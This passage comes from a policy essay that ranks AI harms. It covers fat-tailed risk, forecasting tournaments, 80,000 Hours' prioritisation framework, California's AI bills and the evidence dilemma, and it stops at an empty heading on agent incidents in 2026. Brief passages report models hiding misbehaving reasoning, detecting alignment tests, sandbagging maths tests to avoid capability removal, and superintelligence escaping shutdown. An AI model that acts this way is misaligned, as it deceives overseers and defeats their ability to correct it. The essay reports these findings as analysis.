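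He concluded that this effect can easily outweigh discounting. He also derived what he called the dismal theorem. In his model, losing a dollar hurts more the poorer people are, and there is no limit to how much it can hurt. If a catastrophe could leave people with almost nothing and the tail is fat, the expected loss is infinite, and cost-benefit analysis no longer gives a usable answer. In practice, Weitzman argued, when nobody can put a credible limit on the loss, estimates of its expected size are slow to settle on a finite number, even as knowledge improves.

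William Nordhaus, who had defended a higher discount rate in the dispute over climate policy, agreed that fat tails combined with unlimited losses can make the expected loss infinite. But in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on both the kind of uncertainty and people's preferences. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* summarises his view that how much to spend against such events depends on people's attitude to risk, the probability of the event, and society's ability to use new knowledge to prevent it.

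For AI, one of the theorem's conditions fails if we count only deaths among people now alive. The loss then can't exceed about eight billion lives, so expected harm is always finite and the formula for priority still works. Counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives also sets a limit, but it is so high that tiny probabilities would still dominate the ranking.

New knowledge helps more against slow harms than sudden ones because, as Tom Davidson argued, people may not see a sudden danger until it is too late. This is a reason to think autonomous-agent risk has the more dangerous tail. However, uncertainty also fattens the tail of corporate harm, since nobody knows how firmly a few companies with advanced AI could entrench themselves. Fat tails are therefore a reason to estimate the worst outcomes of both kinds of harm, but they are not enough to rank one above the other.

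### Forecasts with a stricter definition

Forecasting tournaments come closer to measuring how likely the worst outcomes are. From June to October 2022, 169 people made and debated forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives separate forecasts for catastrophe and extinction. Catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. The table gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

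| AI disaster by | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

These forecasts imply a fat tail of outcomes by 2100. Extinction would kill ten times as many people as the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe, but the AI experts thought it a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of any size, and the superforecasters thought it more than a sixth as likely. The experts' 3% chance of extinction amounts to 240 million expected deaths. Their 9% chance of a lesser catastrophe would amount to as many only if such catastrophes killed 2.7 billion people on average.

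For 2030, however, the superforecasters thought extinction 100 times less likely than catastrophe, so smaller disasters account for most of the expected deaths. If they are right, a survey that stops in 2030 covers the years when the worst outcomes matter least.

The tournament's AI experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.35%, while the Delphi panel gave 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone. The definitions probably explain much of this sixtyfold gap, because a loss of $100 billion is far more likely than 800 million deaths. Some of the gap may also arise because the Delphi figures are means and the tournament's are medians. If 90 of 100 experts say 0.1% and the other ten say 50%, the median is 0.1% but the mean is about 5.1%.

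One expert's estimate can be far from the mean, as happened with AI welfare (the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer). One of the Delphi experts was more than 99.999% sure that this risk would come to nothing, but the panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 5%. Many experts found this category confusing, so its average deserves less trust than the other categories' averages.

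### How far to trust either group

The Delphi experts may be more worried than most people in their field. The researchers could track two of their recruitment methods, through which they invited 826 experts, of whom 163 took part. Others nominated themselves through a public form. People who already worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a long survey about its dangers. Each expert also rated severity only in the areas they knew best, which may be the areas that worry them most.

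Nobody can yet check whether the panel is well calibrated, meaning that events it calls 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no record as forecasters, and that experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. They say the panel's estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That is a loose standard, since the true figure could be about 2% where the panel estimated 21.5%. It is also suspicious that all 24 risks came out above 5% even with mitigations. One expert asked how much bias came from the habit of choosing round numbers such as 5 or 10.

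The superforecasters' lower figures are not a reliable correction either. Their track record comes mainly from questions that were resolved quickly, and they stopped updating their forecasts about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their answers also depended heavily on how soon they expected advanced AI. In a follow-up survey, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070.

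In both groups, the people who were best at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. This may be evidence that the lower estimates are more accurate, but Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. The institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, reports that few people changed their minds during months of debate, even though the institute offered money for persuading others.

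Poor calibration matters less for ranking AI risks than for setting a budget. If the Delphi panel exaggerated every probability tenfold, the order of the 24 risks would stay the same, but the case for moving money from malaria or road safety to AI would be much weaker. The order would change only if the panel exaggerated some risks more than others. That could easily have happened, because experts disagreed most about risks with no past cases, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

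A less likely risk can still get a higher priority. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI. But when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, they gave AI the largest share, and so did the experts. In the survey after the tournament, the institute also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on catastrophic risks. The superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons and put AI second. Hadshar suggests they thought AI deserved less money in total than nuclear risk but was further from having enough.

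## How 80,000 Hours ranks problems by scale, neglectedness and tractability

How far a problem is from having enough money is one of three things that the careers adviser 80,000 Hours considers when it ranks the world's problems. Its ranking is for people who want to know where one more worker or one more dollar would do the most good. The organisation publishes its reasoning, so anyone can check it. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* builds on a method from the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and defines the three factors as ratios:

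scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved

tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage rise in resources

neglectedness = percentage rise in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying scale, neglectedness and tractability gives the good done per extra dollar, or per extra year of one person's work. The share of the problem solved and the percentage rise in resources cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. In the formula for priority, scale covers probability, severity and the discount factor, while tractability and neglectedness together give the fraction of the risk averted.

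### An extra $10 million for A or B

Suppose people already spend $1 billion a year on the invented harm A and $100 million a year on B, and raising spending on either harm by 1% averts 0.1% of it. Someone then offers another $10 million a year.

| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Current spending per year | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Rise from an extra $10 million | 1% | 10% |
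| Share of the harm averted | 0.1% | 1% |
| Lives saved | 100 | 1,000 |

The $10 million saves ten times as many lives in B only because B's budget is a tenth of the size. If B is also ten times less tractable, so that a 1% increase in its budget averts only 0.01% of the harm, the money saves 100 lives in B as well, and the two harms rank equally.

Neglectedness matters because people usually take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of a budget solves about the same share of the problem. On that assumption, the 10% rise would save about 960 lives in B instead of 1,000, a difference small enough to ignore.

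To compare real problems, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points stand for a factor of ten, then adds the scores. Spending of $1 billion a year earns 4 points for neglectedness and $100 million earns 6, so B would beat A by two points. 80,000 Hours would consider this a close call, as it does any gap of three points or less. It is reasonably confident only when the gap reaches four points, a hundredfold difference. This caution is sensible because all three scores are rough, and adding them also adds their errors. 80,000 Hours itself doesn't believe those of its scores that imply one problem is 10,000 times as worthwhile as another.

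### When a small budget misleads

B's budget is useful only for estimating the share of B that $10 million would avert. Anyone who already knew that share was 1% would not need the budget, and the budget is a poor guide if returns increase with scale.

For example, B might require an inspection service that costs $150 million a year. With less, the inspectors can't visit every company, and the most dangerous companies make sure they aren't visited. B has $100 million, so another $10 million achieves almost nothing, and a donor with only that much should give it to A and save 100 lives. A government that could add $50 million at once might avert 10% of B and save 10,000 lives, while the same sum would save about 500 in A. B is equally neglected in both cases. 80,000 Hours thinks such increasing returns are uncommon for whole problems and more likely within single organisations. That may be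 true of research, where many small projects can each find something, but the claim is less convincing for enforcement or for international agreements that fail unless nearly everyone takes part.

A problem can also be neglected because researchers have looked at it and given up. 80,000 Hours uses ageing as its example. Almost two thirds of the world's ill health results from ageing in some way, yet only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think it is very hard to do. Neglect is a good sign only when people have bad reasons for it, such as not caring about the victims. Hopeless problems should score low on tractability, but that score is usually the hardest of the three to estimate. An analyst can measure a small budget and still overestimate what more money would do.

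Work on autonomous-agent risk was probably neglected for both bad and fair reasons. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* recalls that in 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If he was wrong, people who stayed away because they agreed with him had a bad reason. Others may have stayed away because nobody knew how to design a useful experiment on machines that did not exist. That was a fair reason at the time, but it is weaker now that researchers can test working agents.

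The results also depend on how broadly an analyst defines each problem, so a fair comparison needs problems of similar breadth. Malaria looks more promising than global health because it is one of the best parts of global health to work on. Similarly, stopping landlords from sharing confidential data through one company's software will look better than "the risk of rogue AI", and a cheap test for one dangerous behaviour in AI agents will look better than "corporate abuse of AI".

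### The turn towards advanced AI

In April 2025 80,000 Hours decided to focus on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can. It had put risks from AI among its top problems since 2016, mainly because a powerful AI might develop goals that conflict with human interests. As part of the new strategy, it placed a second AI problem near the top, the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* says that so few people work on this danger that joining them might be even more important than working on AI takeover.

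In July 2026 80,000 Hours ranked power-seeking AI first among its core problems, ahead of the extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics, though it described the three as nearly tied. War between great powers came fourth, followed by factory farming, global health and climate change. Gradual disempowerment was on a separate list of emerging priorities. The ranking had no numerical scores, because the organisation also weighed evidence that such scores leave out.

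Power-seeking AI is another name for autonomous-agent risk. Corporate-amplification harm has no entry of its own. The entries on power concentration and gradual disempowerment cover its worst outcomes, but no entry covers higher rents or refused insurance claims. Their absence reflects a judgement that an additional person would usually achieve more by working on something else. The list leaves out most problems that people work on, so the absence of these harms does not show that they are minor.

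Putting AI takeover first only because extinction is the largest imaginable harm would be the reverse error. 80,000 Hours gives other reasons and explains how its ranking depends on them. It thinks AI and pandemics would plausibly still come first without its concern for future generations and animals, provided that AGI transforms the world and arrives as soon as 2030. If it also gave up that view of AGI, its focus on catastrophes and its openness to work that may well fail, global health might come first. So a critic of the ranking can dispute the AGI forecast rather than Bostrom's argument about future lives.

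Much also depends on tractability. In a note to its ranking, 80,000 Hours finds it plausible that 10,000 determined people could lower the risk from AI by one percentage point. That would save an expected 80 million people now alive, or 8,000 per worker, which is perhaps 20 times as many as one person could save by donating to global health throughout a career. On these figures, the two careers would save the same number of people if the group lowered the risk by only a twentieth of a point. Nobody has measured what such a group would achieve, so the one-point estimate is a judgement, like Charles Jones's figure for the effectiveness of spending.

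### Who works on each kind of harm

The number of people working on AI risks has grown quickly, but estimates differ depending on who is counted. Most of the estimates below come from 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, and the last two come from its ranking pages.

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People reducing catastrophic AI risks, 2022 | About 300 |
| People in organisations that call their work AI safety, 2025 | About 1,100 |
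| People working on major AI risks, more recent estimate | A few thousand |
| People reducing AI risks worldwide, upper limit | 10,000 |
| People working directly on AI-enabled concentration of power | Tens |

Stephen McAleese made the 2025 count of 1,100 people, only about 600 of whom do technical research. He probably missed some, since many people do similar work in organisations that don't use the label. Even a few thousand people would be few compared with the number working on other causes. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has between 3,000 and 4,000 employees.

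80,000 Hours puts annual spending on AI alignment and control at about $1 billion. It calls this an upper estimate, accurate only to an order of magnitude. That would be more than $900,000 for each of 1,100 people, so the true amount may well be lower. If it is $100 million, the neglectedness score rises from 4 to 6 and an extra dollar achieves ten times as much, other things being equal.

80,000 Hours has no comparable count of the people who hold companies to account for harm they do with AI. The $135 million that the renters' lawyers received in the RealPage litigation covers only one dispute, and leaves out the federal and state prosecutors who worked on cases about the same software and the officials who regulate insurers. Most of these people would not describe their job as AI accountability. They enforce competition or insurance law, and some of the companies they investigate now use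 AI.

Ageing research has a similar difficulty, because most progress on ageing probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the people who work on a problem directly, then lowers the tractability score because others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Under that rule, corporate accountability for AI would look very neglected but less tractable. An analyst who counted only direct work without lowering the tractability score would make it look far too promising. The same mistake can happen with work on making AI follow instructions, because companies already pay engineers to do this so that customers will buy their AI.

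The totals also depend on how "AI safety" is defined. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from biased hiring to an agent that escapes control. On their definition, many academics who study discrimination and privacy would count as safety researchers, and the total would be much larger than 1,100. The published figures therefore show that work on catastrophic AI risk is small next to global health, on which the world spends about $300 billion a year, but not whether it is smaller than work on corporate accountability for AI.

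### How tractable each kind of harm is

According to *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, doubling the resources spent on a problem might reduce the damage by 10% to 100% where progress is easy, but might solve only another 1% where it is slow. If corporate harm were at 10% and agent risk at 1%, that difference in tractability alone would cancel the advantage agent risk gets from a budget ten times smaller.

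Remedies for corporate harms are better tested. Prosecutors used existing competition law to limit RealPage's use of confidential data, without needing new technology. But those who profit from a practice can hire lawyers and lobbyists to defend it, and cases such as the one against UnitedHealth take years. A company that loses one case can also look for another legal way to earn the same money. Sætra and Danaher mention a suspicion that large technology companies try to create an impression of responsible self-regulation to avoid binding law.

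With autonomous agents, researchers are less sure what works. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, most respondents said alignment was harder than other problems in AI. 80,000 Hours gives the example of OpenAI researchers who could read the reasoning a model wrote before it acted, and tried training it not to write about misbehaving. This could lead the model to hide such thoughts while it went on misbehaving, so that it seemed safer but the danger was harder to see.

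The small number of developers makes the risk from advanced AI easier to reduce. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 researchers work on the most advanced AI, and most of them work for a handful of companies. A government that persuaded those companies to adopt a good safeguard would cover much of the risk at once. Reforming how companies use AI, by contrast, means dealing with landlords, insurers, employers and advertisers in many industries. This advantage may not last, since advanced AI could become cheap enough for many more groups to build. The same few developers can also cooperate to resist a rule they dislike.

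This suggests that a modest sum is more likely to get a result if spent on opposing a specific corporate practice, while work on agents has a smaller chance of a much larger result. The framework treats a 10% chance of solving an entire problem as equal to a guaranteed 10% reduction in it, so it gives no extra weight to reliability. Corporate harms are also not tractable at every stage, since the Delphi experts expected practical measures to do less about power centralisation than about dangerous capabilities.

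### Measures that reduce both

An analyst who cannot tell which of two harms is more neglected or more tractable may still find measures that reduce both. The main candidates are audits, legal liability and mandatory incident reporting, though each works somewhat differently for companies and for agents.

Auditors would check an insurer's software by comparing the hospital stays it predicts with the care patients turned out to need. They would test an agent by putting it in a simulated office and watching whether it exceeds its instructions. Both tests require a legal right to inspect a company's systems, which a legislature can grant once for every kind of AI. Audits are probably less reliable for advanced agents because, unlike a program that predicts hospital stays, these agents can react to being examined. 80,000 Hours cites evidence that the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 could tell when researchers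 were testing its alignment and take this into account in its responses. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, found that some models did worse on maths tests when they had reason to think that a high score would lead researchers to remove their maths ability.

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which compensates victims and gives the company a reason to be careful. It suits refused claims and inflated rents, where victims can calculate their losses. It is weaker against catastrophes, because a company that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay only what it owns, and after an extinction nobody is left to sue. Insurance has a similar limit, because it pools many people's separate risks, and no pool can pay if everyone suffers the loss at once. Courts could partly correct for liability's weakness by making companies pay extra for a small accident that might easily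 have been a large one, which would give an AI developer a reason to prevent the larger one too.

Compulsory incident reports would help mainly by improving the evidence. Few of the Medicare Advantage patients who were refused nursing care appealed, so nobody knows how many of the unchallenged refusals were wrong. If insurers had to report what happened to a sample of the patients who did not appeal, researchers could estimate that number. Reports of AI agents that exceeded their instructions would show whether such events are becoming more common or more serious. Companies have reasons to withhold both kinds of report, so the rule would need inspectors and protection for employees who speak up. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's employment agreements restricted staff from warning the authorities about safety risks.

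A measure that reduces two harms can save fewer lives than one that concentrates on a single harm. Suppose $10 million spent on audits does 60% as much against each harm as the same money spent on a specialised project. With the original numbers, audits save 60 lives in A and 600 in B, for a total of 660, while a project devoted to B saves 1,000. If B is ten times less tractable, audits save 60 lives in each, for a total of 120, while either specialised project saves 100. Joint measures are therefore most attractive when the two harms are close in priority, or when nobody knows which should come first.

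### The case for working together

Sætra and Danaher think that people on both sides should work together, based on two ordinary principles of risk management. Proportionality means that the effort against each risk should match its size. Alignment, in the risk-management sense, means that an organisation should consider its risks as a whole so that its responses fit together. They imagine a chemical company that faces spills now and, because it uses so much energy and carbon, a long-term threat to its entire business. If one executive raised the spills and another raised the long-term threat, a competent board would prevent the spills and start changing the business rather than ask the two to fight over which risk was real.

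The comparison is a good one, but the board controls one budget and can order both executives to cooperate, while people who work on AI risks answer to different funders, universities and voters. Sætra and Danaher therefore look for agreement on particular policies. Each side could accept that the other has reasonable concerns and support a law that covers both kinds of harm while politicians are paying attention. Following a suggestion by Stix and Maas, they mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as areas where even hostile critics might cooperate.

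They say the chance of such a truce may be slim. Emily Bender has said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms, because they arrived late and ignored earlier research. Someone who agrees with her can still vote for the same audit law as people worried about extinction. The disagreements get harder, and the ranking matters again, when a law has to specify what the auditors look for, or how many of them test for discrimination and how many for loss of control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose judging each effort on its merits, whatever the name of the field it comes from, and including researchers on both social and catastrophic harms in political discussions of AI safety.

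### Whether better institutions would be enough

Some critics go further and say that there is little need for separate work on AI takeover, because fixing familiar human failings would prevent it anyway. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. The failings include ignorance, recklessness and selfishness, in groups as well as in individuals. A developer may use poor training data, a user may trust a system too much, and a regulator may favour an industry. The argument runs roughly as follows:

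1. AI can threaten human existence only in combination with human failings.
2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the threat.
3. There are already good reasons to reduce them, whether or not AI could cause extinction.
4. So there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes over.

Much of this is persuasive. Commercial pressure makes companies careless, and a regulator that can stop a dishonest insurer is better prepared to stop a reckless AI developer. If reforming institutions would prevent nearly all of the danger, technical research on agents could add little and would deserve a low priority.

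Swoboda and colleagues doubt that human failings cause every case. Researchers working separately might each behave responsibly and still produce discoveries that are dangerous in combination. A defender can answer that failing to foresee the combination was itself a failing. But if every harm from technology counts as human failure, the opening premise is true by definition and doesn't help identify what to fix.

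They also question whether people can overcome their failings well enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most respected AI scientists, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. Institutions that rely on such experts will make mistakes. Most institutions improve by learning from accidents, but if a superintelligent AI escapes control, humanity may not get a second chance.

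The last step of the argument is the weakest. If half of B's expected deaths came from carelessness and excellent institutions prevented four fifths of those, B would still have 60,000 expected deaths. A technical project that averted 1% of them would save 600 lives. Whether the project deserved the next $10 million would depend on what else the money could do, as with any project.

Good institutions would also have to know what to require. A well-funded, fully independent regulator could order every developer to prove that its agents will accept being shut down, but someone would first have to work out what counts as proof. A well-run government would probably pay for that research itself.

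## California's 2024 veto, the agent incidents of 2026 and waiting for evidence

In 2024 California's legislature tried to regulate the most advanced AI before anyone had shown that it could cause a catastrophe. Its bill, SB 1047, would have applied to companies that spent more than $100 million on training a large model or $10 million on adapting one, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the bill also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for the computing power used in training. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that these companies would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off any model they controlled. The attorney general could have held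 them liable if a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to choosing models by their cost and computing power, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so, and the public would then feel safer than it was. He also objected that the bill ignored how companies used their models. A large model would face strict rules even for basic tasks, whether or not it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wrote that any California law "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

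Newsom agreed with the bill's sponsor that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, so he did not make the nearness error in its simple form. But in the 30 days before the veto he had signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks", while he left the undocumented risk of a major catastrophe to further study, including an analysis of leading models by a group of academics.

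Newsom's point about smaller models is a claim about where the danger is most likely to come from, which is a fair thing to argue about when ranking risks. But if he was right, that was a reason to extend the bill to small models as well, and the veto left both large and small models without these rules. The blogger thezvi disputed his point about use in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that a state can't enforce limits on use against the people who have a dangerous model, let alone against the model itself, so developers have to make it safe from the start. That argument is persuasive for a model that could help anyone attack a power grid, but much less so for an insurer's software, because a regulator can visit the insurer's offices and check what the software does there.

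Legal Dive reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said that after the veto, companies building a powerful technology would "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* quotes him calling the veto a setback for everyone who believes in "oversight of massive corporations". He defended a bill about catastrophes with an argument about corporate power. The argument fits because the bill would have restrained the companies whose incentives worry Ted Chiang.

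Exactly a year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down. Loss of control over a model counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, but a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt.

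The difference between the two bills roughly matches a distinction that Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) draw in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports give governments evidence.

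They answer the complaint about thresholds in the same way. If a state uses a model's cost to decide who must register, the worst mistake it can make is to give a harmless company extra paperwork. This is a good defence of SB 53's reporting duties, but it doesn't cover SB 1047's liability provisions, where a badly chosen threshold could have been expensive.

### The evidence dilemma

Every legislature that regulates AI faces some version of Newsom's problem. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare for governments, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Lawmakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

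Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose a law written today would avert 60% of some harm, and a law written after three years of research would avert 90%. Let p be the chance that the harm arrives during those three years. Waiting is better if:

90% × (1 − p) > 60%

This is true whenever p is below one third, so waiting looks sensible unless the danger is close. But the calculation assumes that lawmakers cannot change the early law. If they can replace it after three years, acting now averts 60% of the harm if it comes soon and 90% if it comes later, which is better than waiting whenever p is above zero. Early laws have drawbacks, and industries that have adapted to a law often resist changing it, so real cases lie somewhere between a law that cannot be changed and one that can be freely replaced. Still, a legislature unsure about the evidence can improve its position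 a good deal by writing laws that expire or that a regulator can amend.

Waiting also helps only if evidence arrives, and Casper and colleagues give reasons to expect that evidence to be distorted. Companies choose what to publish. After Bing's chatbot began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft never released a public report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily test whether a language model insults a group of people, and developers can train it not to, but the trained model may still associate the group with worse jobs or traits, which is harder to detect.

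Some harms leave no record until they happen. Casper and colleagues point out that the shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before the flight that killed its crew, and that these successes encouraged people to neglect the engineers' warnings. The successes were weak evidence of safety, because even if the risk was one in 100 per launch, as NASA's engineers thought, a shuttle had a 91% chance of surviving nine launches in a row.

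People have also used the demand for evidence to dismiss near harms. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at Stanford, who dismissed policies against AI discrimination because "there really hasn't been massive evidence" of it. Many people who want governments to concentrate on documented harms would rank discrimination first. A standard of proof high enough to exclude rogue agents can also exclude many of those harms, depending on who decides what counts as massive evidence.

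Industries have good reasons to ask for such a standard. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and Casper and colleagues find similar language in the debates over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They also note that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not list. None of this makes the call wrong, and they warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a lobbyist. But "we need more research" deserves the same scrutiny as any other policy, including asking what findings would lead its supporters to act.

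### Waiting for a warning

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a more specific proposal in their July 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which is to put present harms first until particular warning signs appear. They grant for the sake of argument that superintelligent AI is possible, but argue that it would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs until mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran without human workers. They accept that an AI could kill on a huge scale if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, but argue that people could see that coming and stop it.

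Richards and colleagues call these steps checkpoints, meaning red flags that show when the hypothetical risk has become pressing and may need priority. The proposal is attractive because it ties the ranking to facts anyone can observe. It also commits its supporters to changing their minds under conditions named in advance, which most people in this debate don't do.

Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out in steps:

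1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after development had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include the decision to build it, the loss of human control over the resources it needs, full automation of the economy, access to weapons of mass destruction, and the last chance to shut it down.
3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions along the way.

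They dispute the third step, arguing that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks without anyone granting it access, and keep copies of itself in case someone tried to switch it off. The later checkpoints would then fail, but this follows largely from their definition of superintelligence as an intellect far better than people at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion. We can infer little from this argument about agents that are only good at some things, which people may well be able to stop.

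Swoboda and colleagues have better objections to the earliest checkpoint, the decision to build. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, which is hard because models have gained abilities that nobody predicted and developers still understand little of how their models work. Companies would then have to agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, none of the leading laboratories joined, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that these companies would behave better with more money at stake.

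Richards and colleagues also claim that prioritizing existential risk may impair work on known risks, and that "the converse is not true". The second claim holds only if people could prepare for a rogue superintelligence in the time between the first red flag and the disaster. Otherwise, concentrating on present harms until that red flag would do damage.

### When the work has to start

For any harm that has not yet begun, subtraction gives the latest date at which preparation can start:

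latest start = expected arrival − time the safeguard takes

A harm that is eight years off and needs eight years of preparation is therefore as urgent as one that is already here.

The hypothetical harms A and B show when nearness is a good reason to act first. A is already killing people, while B's disaster, if it comes, is ten years away. Suppose a safeguard would remove B's risk completely. If it takes four years to build, people should deal with A first, because they can wait six years to start on the safeguard and lose nothing, while each year of neglecting A may lead to 10,000 deaths. If the safeguard takes ten years to build, a one-year delay would make it too late to prevent any of B's 100,000 expected deaths.

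Putting A first in the four-year case also assumes that somebody will turn to B in year six. By then there will be new harms in the news, and the argument for putting A first will apply to them too. A government that intends to wait should probably set the date and reserve the money in advance.

The rule is harder to use when nobody knows when the harm will arrive, and an average can mislead. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the harm comes in four years, a 50% chance that it comes in eight, and a 25% chance that it comes in sixteen. If the safeguard takes eight years, starting today gives a 75% chance of finishing in time, and waiting a year cuts that to 25%. Applying the rule to the average arrival time, nine years, would wrongly suggest that there is a year to spare. Even an immediate start fails if the harm comes in four years, so it would be worth paying for a cruder measure that is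 ready sooner.

The time a safeguard takes includes the time people need to agree on it. Suppose a warning sign appears five years before a disaster, governments spend one year arguing about what it means, and engineers then need two years to respond. That leaves two years to spare, so waiting for the sign was reasonable. If the engineers need eight years, the response comes four years after the disaster, even if the sign was clear. A checkpoint is useful for ranking only when it comes early enough, and a fully automated economy sounds like a very late checkpoint. People might also have lost much of their power to object by then, as in the slow decline Kulveit and colleagues describe.

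Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), argues that waiting for conclusive evidence is not viable for severe harms, but that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to backfire. The plan therefore addresses some risks now and defers others until there is more evidence about the abilities that would make those risks real. Google DeepMind expects to foresee the deferred risks in time to develop safeguards, as long as safety research speeds up alongside the rest of AI. If it doesn't, a company that defers a risk today may find that its models have improved faster than its safeguards.

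### Preparing without a forecast

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that anyone can supply the numbers needed for such planning. Casper and colleagues quote their view that estimating the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful", because there are no past cases to calibrate against. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not commit to drastic measures based on speculative estimates.

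The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues for resilience, which means acting before a harm occurs to reduce the damage when it does. It prefers measures that would be worthwhile under many different futures, such as stronger defences for computer networks, research on AI's risks, and better monitoring of how people use AI. It opposes attempts to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, partly because a society that relies on a few companies' systems is vulnerable if one of them fails.

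Bengio and colleagues also give resilience an important role, without the scepticism about forecasts. They make no policy recommendations, but they expect other safeguards to fail sometimes and describe measures that would help a society absorb the damage and recover. Their examples are strengthening critical infrastructure, developing tools that detect AI-generated content, and building institutions that can respond to new threats. A hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is better protected against criminals, a faulty software update and an escaped agent, even if its managers don't know which will come first or when.

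This is a strong position for harms that a society can absorb, and it eases the evidence dilemma, because few people will regret having secure hospitals. It is weaker against the worst outcomes, because preparation can't help people recover from extinction, and some kinds of permanent authoritarian rule would leave nobody free to organise a recovery. Narayanan and Kapoor can rightly reply that resilience makes a small disaster less likely to grow into a large one, but how much less likely is still a question about probability. They can't entirely avoid such estimates. A government that spends its whole AI budget on resilience and none on preventing an AI takeover has in effect judged that a takeover is very unlikely or that money can't prevent it.

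### What agents did in the summer of 2026

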